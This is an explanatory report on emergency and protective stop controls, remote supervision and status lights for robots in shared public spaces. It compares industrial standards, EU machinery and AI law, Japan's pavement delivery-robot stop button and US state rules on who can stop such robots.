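# Stop controls, human override and status signals for robots in shared spaces

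## How robots are stopped and how they show what they are doing

Delivery robots, humanoids, driverless taxis and service robots now move through streets, shops and restaurants among people who never learned to operate them. A bystander is someone near a robot who neither operates it nor uses its service. The operator is the person or company that runs the robot, on site or remotely. When something goes wrong, the operator may be in another city, and a bystander may be the only person close enough to reach the robot.

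An override channel is any control that lets a person change what the robot is doing, such as a button, an app, a phone line, a voice link or a manual control. A status signal is a light, sound, display, gesture or label that tells people what state the robot is in. Engineers developed both for industrial machinery, where trained staff handle the controls. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) then wrote the results into standards.

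### Emergency stop, protective stop, pause and takeover

People use "stopping the robot" for several different events. An emergency stop is a control that a person triggers to end a danger. It overrides all other commands and stays in force until someone resets it. A protective stop comes from the machine's own safety system, for example when a person steps too close. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, in the manual for ABB's IRC5 industrial robot controller, describes the typical arrangement, in which nobody has to press anything because presence sensors feed the controller's protective inputs.

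A pause is an ordinary operating command. The robot halts but keeps its power and its task, and it carries on when the next command arrives. A takeover changes who is driving, and the robot need not halt. Either someone nearby takes manual control, or a worker elsewhere starts to steer over a communications link, which is called remote operation. This changes the robot's control mode, which is whether it is acting by itself, being driven remotely, or stopped.

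A single robot may combine several of these. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the four-legged RBQ robot may halt or cut its motor power when it detects a fall, its battery runs low, the controller app sends a stop command, or an interrupt signal arrives during an automatic mission. It also has an emergency stop button on its rear. All of these stops can look the same to somebody watching, but a paused robot may move off again on a routine command, while one in emergency stop may not.

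### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

"Emergency" and "protective" describe what triggers a stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies how the motion ends, dividing stops into three categories according to what happens to the motor power. IEC (2021) published the current edition, 6.1, in September 2021, and the catalogue entry for IEC's *Amendment 1* (2021) lists a seventh edition in development.

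A category 0 stop removes power at once. According to the *Glossaries* of one robot-arm manual, each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path as it stops. The manual gives this stop as an option when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety part of the control system develops a fault. Removing power makes sense after a fault because a controlled stop would depend on a control system that may not be reliable.

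A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing power. For example, according to Standard Bots' *Safety*, pressing the emergency stop on the Core robot arm's control box slows the arm in a controlled manner, then cuts power to the motors and engages the brakes. ABB's IRC5 controller similarly uses the motors to bring the arm to rest, and the power goes off after about one second.

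A category 2 stop is a controlled halt that leaves the power on. A robot arm like those described in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* stays on its trajectory as it slows down, and its drives remain powered after it stops. This is useful for a pause because the arm can hold its position and resume quickly. However, a stray command or a fault can make a powered motor move again, so category 2 is unsuitable for an emergency. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out for shutdown in the event of danger. An emergency stop can use only category 0 or 1.

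A robot arm on a fixed base tolerates a loss of power fairly well, but a four-legged robot drops. A walking humanoid can fall on people nearby, a danger that Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* describes. Engineers therefore use the term "safe state" for the condition in which a stopped robot poses the least danger, which for some robots is not "power off".

### What ISO 13850 asks of an emergency stop

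ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out what an emergency stop has to do on nearly any machine. The 2015 edition is the third and is still current, though ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and in every operating mode, and it takes priority over all the machine's other functions. ISO makes an exception for protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person, which the stop must leave intact. Once pressed, the button latches, and start commands have no effect on the stopped operations until a person deliberately releases it. Releasing the button must not set the machine moving until somebody gives a separate start command.

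The reset rule is inconvenient for robots on pavements because the reset has to happen at the stop device itself. If a passer-by presses a button on the robot's body, somebody has to walk up to the robot and release the button, which a remote worker cannot do. An operator with a large fleet and few people on the street therefore has a reason to dislike public buttons that is unrelated to safety.

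The colours of stop buttons come from IEC 60204-1, the standard to which ISO refers designers for electrical requirements. Schneider Electric's *What should the colours of pushbutton heads typically represent?* reproduces the rule. The emergency stop actuator (the part a person pushes) must be red, and any background immediately around it must be yellow. IEC reserves this combination for emergency devices. An ordinary stop button is preferably black. It may be red, though preferably not near an emergency device, and must never be green. A pause button that follows these rules will not look like an emergency stop, which helps people who have never seen the machine.

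ISO 13850 also calls for an emergency stop that people can press without first thinking through the consequences. The stop must therefore end hazardous movement without creating additional hazards or requiring further intervention. Bystanders need this because they cannot know the consequences. But it is hard to achieve on a machine that may topple when its motors lose power. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and any standard written for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over it. The maker of an unusual robot therefore has some room to argue for another solution.

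The other clause makes the emergency stop a complementary measure, which may not replace safeguards. The robot's sensors, speed limits and protective stops must provide the main protection, and the button is there for when they fail. A design that relies on a passer-by to press a button in time wrongly treats the button as the main protection.

ISO also tells designers to guard the button against accidental presses, either by its position or with a protective collar. This causes few problems on a factory floor, because the staff know where the button is. In public, the more a designer shields the button from sleeves, bags and children, the harder it is for a frightened stranger to see and press.

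### Wireless stops and lost links

Unlike a button wired into the robot's body, a stop control on a handheld remote or tablet depends on radio, so its designer has to decide what happens when the radio fails. IEC 62745, *Safety of machinery* (2017), covers wireless controls that an operator uses to command a machine. It defines two kinds of stop. In an active stop, the operator's device sends a stop signal. In a passive stop, the machine halts because it is receiving no valid signal, which can happen when the battery is flat, the device is too far away or there is radio interference.

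The receiver on the machine triggers the passive stop when it no longer gets valid messages. The operator's device therefore keeps sending neutral messages that don't move the machine, even when the operator is giving no command. Each message can carry an address, so that the right machine responds, and a code for detecting errors. One accepted design keeps the chance of an undetected corrupted message below 1 in 100 million on a channel where one bit in a thousand arrives wrong.

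Restoring a lost link must not by itself restart anything hazardous. Before a restart, the receiver must get a neutral message, and the operator must then act deliberately, for example by releasing a control and pressing it again. Otherwise, a robot that lost contact while someone held the joystick forward could lurch ahead as soon as contact returned.

The 2017 edition is in force. A draft of the second edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), went to a vote that closed in February 2026, and its wording may still change. The draft would require an automatic stop on every safety-related wireless control. According to a note in the draft, IEC 60204-1 does not allow a wireless emergency stop to be the only means of triggering a machine's emergency stop. The draft would also require a key, an access code or similar protection against unauthorised use in all cases, where the 2017 edition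 requires this only if the application needs it. This is sensible protection against hijacking, but it also confirms that the wireless control is meant for the operator, so a bystander will need another way to stop the robot.

Spot, a four-legged robot, turns off its motor power if it loses contact with a device that has authority to stop it. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* explains that each of these devices must check in at intervals within a set timeout, and that the robot also cuts power if a device checks in but refuses permission to operate. Because an abrupt cut makes the robot drop, Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* lists a gentler option, in which the robot stops and sits down before losing power. The immediate cut matches stop category 0, and the gentler one resembles category 1. Spot also has a physical stop button at the rear of its body, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*.

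Losing a link stops a robot only if the designer has made movement depend on the link. Up to software version 3.2, Spot's motors would not start unless the check-in service was running; from version 3.3, users can run the robot without it. A robot that navigates by itself can in principle continue down the street with nobody connected, and it may show no outward sign of this. A passive stop can also leave a robot in a bad place, such as a doorway or a road crossing, because interference or a dead spot in radio coverage will halt it wherever it is.

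### Three questions about any stop control

The engineering leaves three questions open once a robot leaves the factory:

1. Who may stop the robot?
2. Can that person find and reach the control in time?
3. What does the robot do when stopped?

The right to stop a machine rarely comes up in a factory, where everyone present works for the site or has its permission to be there. Clearpath Robotics, which makes unmanned ground vehicles, tells site personnel that pressing an emergency stop is the only acceptable way to interact with a vehicle in autonomous operation. On a pavement, no employer has given bystanders such instructions. They may stop a robot only if they have an interruption right, which is an entitlement, in law or by design, for someone other than the operator to stop a robot. Putting a red button within everyone's reach grants this right by design, whatever the law provides.

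Whether the person can act in time depends on distance. The distance a robot covers before it stands still has two parts, one for the delay before braking begins and one for the braking itself:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

A hypothetical robot travels at 6 km/h (1.67 m/s), a brisk walking pace. It starts braking 0.2 seconds after a stop is triggered and slows at 2 m/s². It covers 1.67 × 0.2 = 0.33 m before braking starts and 1.67² / (2 × 2) = 0.70 m while braking, so it stops in about 1.0 m. For comparison, Rainbow Robotics tells users of its four-legged robot to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground for safety-related stops, and more on slopes or uneven floors.

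Now keep the robot the same and change only the delay:

| Illustrative route to a stop | Delay | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button already under someone's hand | 0.2 s | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| Lost link, with a 2-second timeout | 2 s | 3.3 m | 4.0 m |
| Person needs 5 seconds to find and press the button | 5 s | 8.3 m | 9.0 m |
| 30-second phone call to the operator | 30 s | 50 m | about 51 m |

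In the last row, the only override channel is a phone number on the robot's side. The robot travels about 50 m before anyone begins to slow it down, so better brakes would barely shorten the total stopping distance. A phone line is too slow to prevent a collision, but it can help when a robot is blocking a ramp or has driven into a garden.

If a person stands 3 m in front of this robot, braking takes up 0.7 m of the gap, and the remaining 2.3 m gives everyone involved just under 1.4 seconds to notice, decide and trigger the stop. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 12 km/h it would be 2.8 m. A stop button also helps only if someone can reach it. Both four-legged robots described above have theirs at the rear, so a person in front of an approaching robot would have to get round the robot to press it.

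How a robot behaves when stopped depends on its category and its safe state. It may stand, sit, drop or roll to a halt. It may also block a path, with its stop button latched, until somebody resets it.

### Coloured lights and the people who can read them

A person who knows what a robot is doing may not need to stop it, and one who does need to stop it must first see that something is wrong. How far an observer correctly works out what a robot is signalling or about to do is its legibility. Industrial machines rely here on a colour code for indicator lights. *indicator coloring scheme*, a discussion thread among control engineers, reproduces the code from the European version of IEC 60204-1:

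| Colour of light | Condition of the machine | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Emergency, dangerous condition | Act at once, for example by pressing the emergency stop |
| Yellow | Abnormal, may become critical | Monitor or intervene |
| Green | Normal | Optional |
| Blue | Needs the operator's intervention | Carry out the required action |
| White | Neutral, for cases where no other colour fits | Monitor |

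As the last column shows, each colour is an instruction to someone working at the machine. Blue shows this most clearly, because it means that the operator must now do something and is expected to know what.

The general rules behind the table are in IEC 60073, *Basic and safety principles for man-machine interface, marking and identification* (2002). This sixth edition is still current, and a seventh is in development. IEC wrote it for personnel who monitor and control equipment, and names their main tasks as supervision and intervention. The choice of code depends on those tasks, and the code should match the one on other equipment in the same plant. Both conditions assume a reader who returns to the same machines every day and can learn their codes. IEC also cautions that a single means of coding is often not enough, so shape, position, flashing or sound should support colour. Schneider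 Electric notes in *How To Choose the Right Push Buttons/Pilot Light’s Color for Your Machine* (2022) that a control panel can look like a Christmas tree to anyone who cannot decode it.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2007), number IEC 61310-1, covers safety signals to "exposed persons" as well as to operators. Makers of mobile robots have also begun to signal to people around the machine. Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Shelf Carrier User Guide* (2021) describes a warehouse robot with light bands on all four sides that show its status. Its white front lamps and red rear lamps blink to signal a turn, much as on a car. However, Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2023) limits the robot to industrial locations with restricted public access.

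The common colour code starts to break down when makers choose their own colours. On Spot, according to the *Spot User Guide*, solid green means that the motors are on, and blinking orange means a serious error or a perception fault. An operator can reasonably read that green as "normal", but a pedestrian used to traffic lights might read it as "safe to approach", even though the robot is able to move when the light is green. The service robot in *Care-O-bot 4 Signals* shows cyan, which is not one of the five industrial colours, on its base when it is operational, and it shows the same red for an emergency stop as for a failed component. Whether the public understands such lights has to be tested by experiment. The five industrial colours also describe only the condition of the machine, so they don't show whether the robot is acting by itself or being driven by somebody far away, which a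 bystander may badly want to know.

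## European Union law: a stop control for the operator and the overseer

Two laws and a standard are relevant to a robot in a public building in the European Union (EU): the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act and ISO 13482, ISO's safety standard for service robots. A hypothetical cleaning robot in a railway station illustrates how they relate. It scrubs the floor of the main hall while passengers walk around it, and detects people with a camera system that its maker trained by machine learning. The robot has a red stop button at the rear. A worker in a distant control room looks after it and a dozen others.

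Most of the relevant requirements come from machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Robots already on the market under the directive can stay there, so stations will probably use machines built to the older rules for years. The Regulation excludes means of transport on rail networks, but that exclusion should not cover a robot that scrubs a station floor, because it does not transport people.

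Its Annex III sets out health and safety requirements for machines and distinguishes operators from exposed persons. An "operator" is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so the term refers to individuals, not the company that runs the robot. An "exposed person" is anyone wholly or partly inside a danger zone, such as a passenger who walks close to the scrubber. Read literally, the definition of "operator" also covers a passenger who wheels a stalled robot out of a doorway, though the legislators almost certainly didn't intend that.

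### The stopping rules and their exceptions

Every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stop commands take priority over start commands. Once the machine has stopped, the power to its motors must go off. If the power stays on for operational reasons, as in a category 2 stop, the control system must monitor and maintain the standstill.

The rules on emergency stops turn much of ISO 13850 into law, including the latching control and the principle that the stop only backs up other safeguards. The control must also be easy to identify, clearly visible and quick to reach. Annex III does not specify who must be able to reach it.

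Portable machines that a person holds or guides by hand need no emergency stop. Neither does a machine on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. The maker of a legged robot might try to rely on the second reason, since cutting the power makes the robot fall. But this is harder to claim because Annex III also lets an emergency stop trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, so the maker could have the robot sit down as part of the stop.

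The chapter on mobile machines makes a further exception, stating that "Section 1.2.4 does not apply to the travelling function". Section 1.2.4 contains all the rules described so far on normal and emergency stops, so on the scrubber those rules cover the brushes and the suction but not the wheels.

A machine that drives must be able to slow down, stop and stay put safely at every speed, load and gradient that its maker allows for. If it has a driver, the driver must have a main stopping device and, where safety requires it, an independent emergency device. An autonomous machine must work in an enclosed zone, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles near it, or do both if the maker's risk assessment requires it. Nobody can fence off a station hall during opening hours, so the scrubber depends on detection.

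The protective stop is therefore the main legal safeguard for a passenger. The general duty to fit an emergency stop does not by itself cover the part of the robot most likely to hit someone. A sensible manufacturer would still connect the emergency stop button to the wheels, and its risk assessment may well require that.

### What the supervisor sees and may command

European Union law introduces a new role for autonomous mobile machines, the supervisor, who monitors the machine remotely but not necessarily all the time. Where a "supervisory function" is relevant, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether its position is safe. It must also alert the supervisor when a dangerous or unforeseen situation exists or is about to arise and they need to step in.

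Annex III allows the supervisor to use this function only to remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands are available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself while following a supervisor's order, so the worker in the control room cannot order the scrubber to push through a crowd that its sensors have detected.

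If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. This rule is compatible with "non permanent" surveillance if the link and the alerts must run continuously but the person may look away. On that reading, a scrubber that loses its connection in a corner of the hall must stop. Annex III sets no limit on the number of robots per supervisor, and an alert is of little use to a passenger if the only person who receives it is busy with another robot.

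Under the Regulation, a worker who steers the robot with a joystick is a "driver", and the rules for remote-controlled machines apply. Such a machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The last of these is the passive stop used in wireless controls. The rules that apply to the robot therefore depend on its control mode, but Annex III does not require the robot to show that mode to people nearby.

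### Article 14 and the detour through machinery law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, addresses the same robot's software. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and intervene in its operation or use a stop button or similar procedure to bring it to a halt in a safe state. The company using the system has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a passenger who happens to be nearby does not count as one.

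Under Article 6(1), AI counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and if that product needs an assessment by an independent body. For machinery, Annex I of the Machinery Regulation largely determines whether that assessment is needed. Part A of the annex includes machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An independent "notified body" must take part in assessing these machines, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the European Commission on machinery.

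The scrubber's camera system probably belongs in this group, since it uses machine learning to avoid hitting people. The wording would let its maker argue that the software does not evolve, because it stopped learning before the robot left the factory. If that argument succeeded, the camera might fall under Part B, which lists devices for detecting people. A maker can certify Part B products itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group was still waiting for the Commission's first decision listing such standards under the new Regulation.

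The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then changed both the timetable and the route. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation narrows the term "safety component" to exclude software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition would normally exclude a program that plans the shortest cleaning route, but it includes a camera system meant to keep the robot from hitting people.

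The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The new dates are:

| Kind of high-risk AI | New date | Example in the station |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk | 2 December 2027 | A face-identification system added to the robot |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 | The camera system that keeps the robot from hitting people |

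Article 14 itself is no longer due to apply to machinery from the second date, because the Omnibus moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the Act now applies only the classification rule in Article 6(1), an article on testing, and its closing provisions, which do not include Article 14 or Article 50.

The Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that it adopts under powers granted in a law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, provide a level of protection consistent with that Act, and apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery law should therefore eventually require a stop control for the scrubber's overseer. Unless the Commission acts early, only the existing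 Annex III rules on stopping and supervision will cover the robot from January 2027 until August 2028.

### What Article 50 tells a passenger

Article 50 of the AI Act is about transparency. Under its first paragraph, people must be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Other paragraphs cover synthetic content, deepfakes and systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric features. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content.

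If the scrubber answers questions about platforms in a synthetic voice, passengers are interacting with it, and the notice is required unless it is obvious that they are dealing with a machine. The notice is less likely to be required for a silent scrubber that only steers round people, because it is doubtful that this counts as direct interaction and most passengers can see that it is a machine.

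The notice covers only the presence of AI. It need not include who runs the robot, where it will go next, whether anyone is watching through its camera, or how to stop it. If a worker in the control room speaks to passengers through the robot's loudspeaker, this duty does not require anyone to tell them that they are talking to a person.

Under the Omnibus, Article 50 no longer covers high-risk AI in machinery, which probably includes the scrubber's person-detection system. A separate voice assistant is not high-risk merely because it is in the same robot, and Article 50 appears to still cover it. But the recital explaining the change refers to AI-enabled machines as a whole, so a manufacturer might argue that the entire robot is exempt.

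### ISO 13482 is still in revision

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry people, and includes both emergency and protective stops. A commercial floor scrubber fits that scope poorly. The revision widens the scope to what its new title calls service robots, for personal and for professional or commercial use, and excludes industrial and medical robots. *ISO/FDIS 13482* (2025), the project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives the purpose as addressing the hazards of new kinds of robots outside industry.

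Voting on the draft revision that ISO (2024) circulated for comment ran from 27 August to 19 November 2024. ISO registered a final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025 and lists the revision as not yet published.

When it appears, the new edition could give station robots more suitable technical rules on stopping and on showing their status. It would still be a standard for manufacturers, so it could not give passengers the right to press a stop button. Complying with a standard can help a maker prove that its robot is safe, particularly if the EU recognises the standard under the Machinery Regulation. The explanatory notes on autonomous mobile machines for the official guide to the Regulation are also still in preparation, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

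### The passenger in the station hall

Put together, the rules distribute control and information very unevenly:

| Person | Means of stopping the robot | Information the law provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning staff on site | Stop controls on the machine | Instructions, indicators, an account of the robot's planned actions |
| Supervisor in the control room | Remote stop, or a move to a safe position | View of the robot's movement and surroundings, alerts |
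| AI overseer, by August 2028 | Intervention or a halt in a safe state, once the delegated acts apply | Enough to understand and oversee the system |
| Passenger | No control provided for passengers as such | Warnings of certain dangers, possibly a notice that AI is present |

The difference between "people" and "operators" is clearest in the wording on communication. Where relevant, a robot with some autonomy must respond to "people" adequately and appropriately, in words, gestures or movements. It must explain to "operators" what it is going to do and why. A passenger can therefore expect the robot to react to her, but she is not entitled to know its plans.

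If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a warning by sound or light. If its movement is particularly hazardous, signs legible from a safe distance must warn people to keep away. Every mobile machine must also display its power in kilowatts and its mass in kilograms. Annex III does not require it to display a telephone number for the company running it.

A ride-on floor scrubber must have a horn or similar device to alert people, and lights suited to its use. These duties apply only if a driver is on board, so they end when the station replaces the ride-on machine with a driverless one. A remote-controlled machine that could hit or crush people must either signal its movements or have some means of protecting them, so good sensors can satisfy the rule without a signal.

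One provision comes close to letting bystanders intervene. A machine must give a warning before it starts if neither a person nor the machine itself can check that the danger zone is clear. Exposed persons must then have time to leave "or prevent the machinery starting up". The provision does not specify how they would prevent the start, and for mobile machines the European Union limits the warning rule to reversing.

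These rules largely protect bystanders without empowering them. The Machinery Regulation gives the passenger no right to interrupt the robot, but it does not forbid her to press the red button. If the manufacturer has put the button within her reach, she can stop whatever it controls. Whether she is allowed to depends on national law and the station's rules. Her position is no stronger after an accident. The robot must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance when a national authority asks.

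### The case for withholding a public stop

Annex III offers some support for keeping control away from passengers. Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, and makers of mobile machines must, if necessary, prevent unauthorised use of the controls. Where a hazard is involved, a control may take effect only through deliberate action. These rules do not prohibit a public stop button, but a cautious manufacturer could easily read them as a reason not to invite strangers to use one.

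The practical worry is that people may press the button as a joke or by mistake. If 100,000 people pass the scrubber each day and one in 10,000 does this, the robot stops ten times a day. If a member of staff needs ten minutes to reach and reset it each time, it stands idle for 100 minutes a day. In a station with a tenth of the passengers, it would stand idle for only ten minutes. The strength of the objection depends on how often people press such buttons, which the legal texts do not show.

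A stop can also create danger, for example if the scrubber stops at the top of an escalator or across an exit during an evacuation. Annex III requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks, but a manufacturer cannot foresee every place where a passenger might press the button. A trained supervisor with a camera view can choose a better place to stop the machine.

Passengers can already stop the robot, which weakens these arguments. The law requires the scrubber to detect people, so anyone can halt it anywhere, for as long as they like, by standing in its way. Blocking the robot is as open to pranks as pressing a button, but a blocked robot may restart by itself once the person steps aside, because Annex III allows automatic restarts that create no hazard. A false stop therefore costs the company running the robot less when someone blocks it than when someone presses a button.

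But standing in front of the robot stops it only if its sensors are working. A passenger most needs a stop button when the camera has failed to detect a child and the supervisor is looking at another screen. The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep passengers from starting or steering the robot, but a much weaker reason to deny them a button that can only stop it.

EU countries may not keep machines that comply with the Regulation off the market for reasons the Regulation already covers, so a national law that made a public stop button a condition of sale would probably fail. They may set rules to protect people while machines are in use, as long as those rules do not lead to modifications that conflict with the Regulation. A railway company can go further and order robots with a clearly labelled stop button for passengers, similar to the one delivery robots in Japan carry for passers-by.

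## Delivery robots in Japan and the United States: a stop button or a contact plate

Since 1 April 2023, delivery robots that use pavements under Japan's ordinary traffic rules have needed a stop button that people can reach from the front and the rear. In the United States, state laws typically require brakes and a plate with the operator's contact details, but not a stop button for bystanders.

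### The button in Japan's Road Traffic Act

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act created a class called the "remotely operated small vehicle", which covers delivery robots and small machines that carry a person. NEDO's *自動配送ロボット活用の手引き* (2024), a handbook for businesses from a Japanese government research agency, reprints the relevant articles. A vehicle belongs to the class only if it meets standards for size and structure and has an emergency stop device that meets a separate standard.

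The button is therefore part of the definition, and a company that leaves it off can lose access to the pavement. A remotely operable vehicle that doesn't meet the standards may count as a car or a moped, depending on its motor's rated output, according to a circular from the Kagoshima police (鹿児島県警察), *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023).

The robot may be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, not counting its sensors and cameras. These are the same limits that apply to electric wheelchairs. It must have an electric motor, be unable to exceed 6 km/h and have no sharp projections that could hurt a pedestrian. A summary of the law from Japan's economy ministry (経済産業省), *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, gives three requirements for the stop device:

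- It works by a push button that people can easily operate from both the front and the rear.
- The button is easy to identify because its colour differs strongly from its surroundings in lightness, hue or saturation.
- Pressing the button stops the motor immediately.

The industrial standards are stricter than Japan's rules in some respects. Japan accepts any strongly contrasting colour for the button, not only red on yellow, and its three requirements do not mention latching or resetting. A robot may also roll on a slope after its motor stops. The Robot Delivery Association, an industry body that checks robots before they go on the road, addresses this in its own safety standard, which calls for brakes that reliably stop the robot.

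Guidance from the Shimane police (島根県警察), *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024), says that if a robot runs at night, people must be able to identify the stop button easily in the dark. Officers may also tell an operator to clear away anything near the button that makes it hard to press, such as a bag or an advertising board.

### Why the button is there

The Kagoshima circular gives two reasons for the requirement. First, police officers need a way to stop the robot if the communications link fails and nobody can control it. Second, these vehicles can move without remote operation, for example with a rider at the controls, and the button protects people if the remote function switches on unintentionally. The circular does not mention passers-by.

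The Act gives only police officers and traffic wardens an express power to stop a robot. Under Article 15-2, they may stop or move a robot that is likely to seriously endanger traffic or obstruct it, but only in urgent cases and only as far as necessary. The articles on how these vehicles use the road neither give bystanders a similar power nor forbid them to press the button.

A public leaflet from the Tokyo police (警視庁), *人や物を運ぶロボットが公道を通行します* (2023), lists the stop button as compulsory equipment, along with the robot's number and sign. Residents can learn from the list that the button exists, but not when to use it.

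Japan's rules therefore don't expressly give bystanders a right to stop a delivery robot; the right is inferred from the position of the button. This may matter little in practice, because a police officer who comes across a runaway robot has no key, app or training either, and a button that works for officers works equally well for anyone else. The gap matters more if the operator later complains that somebody stopped its robot for no good reason. The robot rules do not settle that dispute, which would fall under general law.

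### Information for the police and for passers-by

The company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission at least a week before its robot starts running there. The notification states who runs the robot, where it will travel, the location and contact details of the remote operation site, and the position and shape of the stop button. One notification covers repeated trips in the same area.

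The Shimane police instruct their staff to find out how the remote worker learns that somebody has pressed the stop button, what the robot does when the link is slow or lost, and how many robots one person can operate. The staff do not judge the machine's safety themselves. Companies normally attach a certificate from the Robot Delivery Association to cover it.

The commission then issues a number, which the company must display on the robot along with a standard sign, but the Act does not require a telephone number. A police officer in Shimane who needs to call the remote worker has to ask headquarters for the contact details in the notification. Officers can also speak to the worker through the robot if it has suitable audio equipment, according to criteria from the Saitama police (埼玉県警察), *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作を行う者に対する指示の基準等*. A passer-by has no access to the notification and must rely on any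 contact details the company chooses to add.

There must at least be a person to contact. "Remote operation" in the Act means that a person can drive the robot forwards and backwards, turn it, change its speed and stop it from a distance. The robot may use its sensors to brake or swerve for an obstacle, but a fully automatic machine that nobody can steer does not qualify. In May 2026, the Robot Delivery Association told a council of officials and companies that one person currently watches at most four robots on monitors under the notification system. When this person intervenes in one robot, the others stop, according to the economy ministry's (経済産業省) minutes, *第１１回 自動走行ロボットを活用した配送の実現に向けた官民協議会 議事要旨* (2026). The association wants to let one person handle more robots and is examining whether constant watching is necessary.

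The sign and number do not show the control mode or whether a stationary robot is about to move. Robots must give way to pedestrians, so the police may intervene if a robot uses sound or light to make a pedestrian give way.

Many people would like clearer signals. PwCコンサルティング's *より配送能力の高い自動配送ロボットの社会受容性に関する調査事業* (2026) reports a December 2025 web survey in which 874 respondents were shown computer-generated videos of delivery robots. Their main safety concerns included how operators would deal with emergencies and how hard it was to notice a robot or read its movements. The robots in the videos were faster, and some were larger, than the pavement rules allow, so the answers apply only loosely to today's machines.

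Disability organisations made more specific requests in interviews. The Japanese Federation of the Deaf asked for flashing lights and a display that shows at a glance whether the robot has stopped or is moving. The national federation for blind people wanted a standard sound at least 10 decibels louder than the surroundings, and two-way contact with the remote worker when something goes wrong. The button requirement does little for blind pedestrians because it relies on colour contrast to make the button easy to find.

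### Plates and brakes in American state law

New Hampshire's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, a typical American statute, requires a delivery robot to have a braking system that can bring it to a controlled stop, and a plate with a unique number and the operator's name and contact information. An operator must monitor or control the robot while it runs, and its owner must have at least $100,000 of liability insurance.

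The statute does not specify who must be able to apply the brakes. A robot that only its own software or a remote worker can stop would therefore comply. The two sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Japan | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|
| Means of stopping | Button within reach from the front and the rear | Brakes capable of a controlled stop |
| Effect | Motor stops immediately | Controlled stop |
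| Speed limit on the pavement | 6 km/h | 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Identification on the robot | Notification number and standard sign | Device number, operator's name and contact details |
| Human involvement | A remote worker able to drive the robot | An operator who monitors or controls it |

The higher speed limit makes New Hampshire's reliance on remote control more questionable. With the same brakes, a robot at 16 km/h needs about seven times the braking distance of one at 6 km/h. Local authorities cannot ban delivery robots, but they can place reasonable restrictions on them in pedestrian areas after hearing from interested parties. It is unclear whether a city could use this power to require a public stop button.

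New Hampshire has separate rules for "mobile carriers", cargo robots that accompany their owner. On pavements and crossings, the owner must stay within 25 feet (7.6 m). A mobile carrier needs brakes but no contact plate, presumably because bystanders can see who is responsible for it. Japan uses a much shorter distance. An operator more than about one or two metres away generally counts as remote, because they can no longer stop the robot at once.

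Rules in other states differed mainly on speed, weight and supervision. *Sharing Spaces with Robots*, an overview from about 2021 by the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center, lists bills from 15 states. It reports that most states limited robots to around 10 mph on pavements, and a few set a limit closer to walking speed. Maximum weights ranged from 80 to 1,000 pounds (36 to 454 kg), and several states excluded the load. Some states required continuous monitoring or control, while others required a person to be available to intervene. The overview describes an operator's label, insurance and working brakes as common to all deployments, and mentions no stop control for the public.

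Most of these states required lights visible from hundreds of feet away, but few required a warning sound. A blind pedestrian may therefore not hear a robot coming, and cannot read its contact plate if the robot blocks the way.

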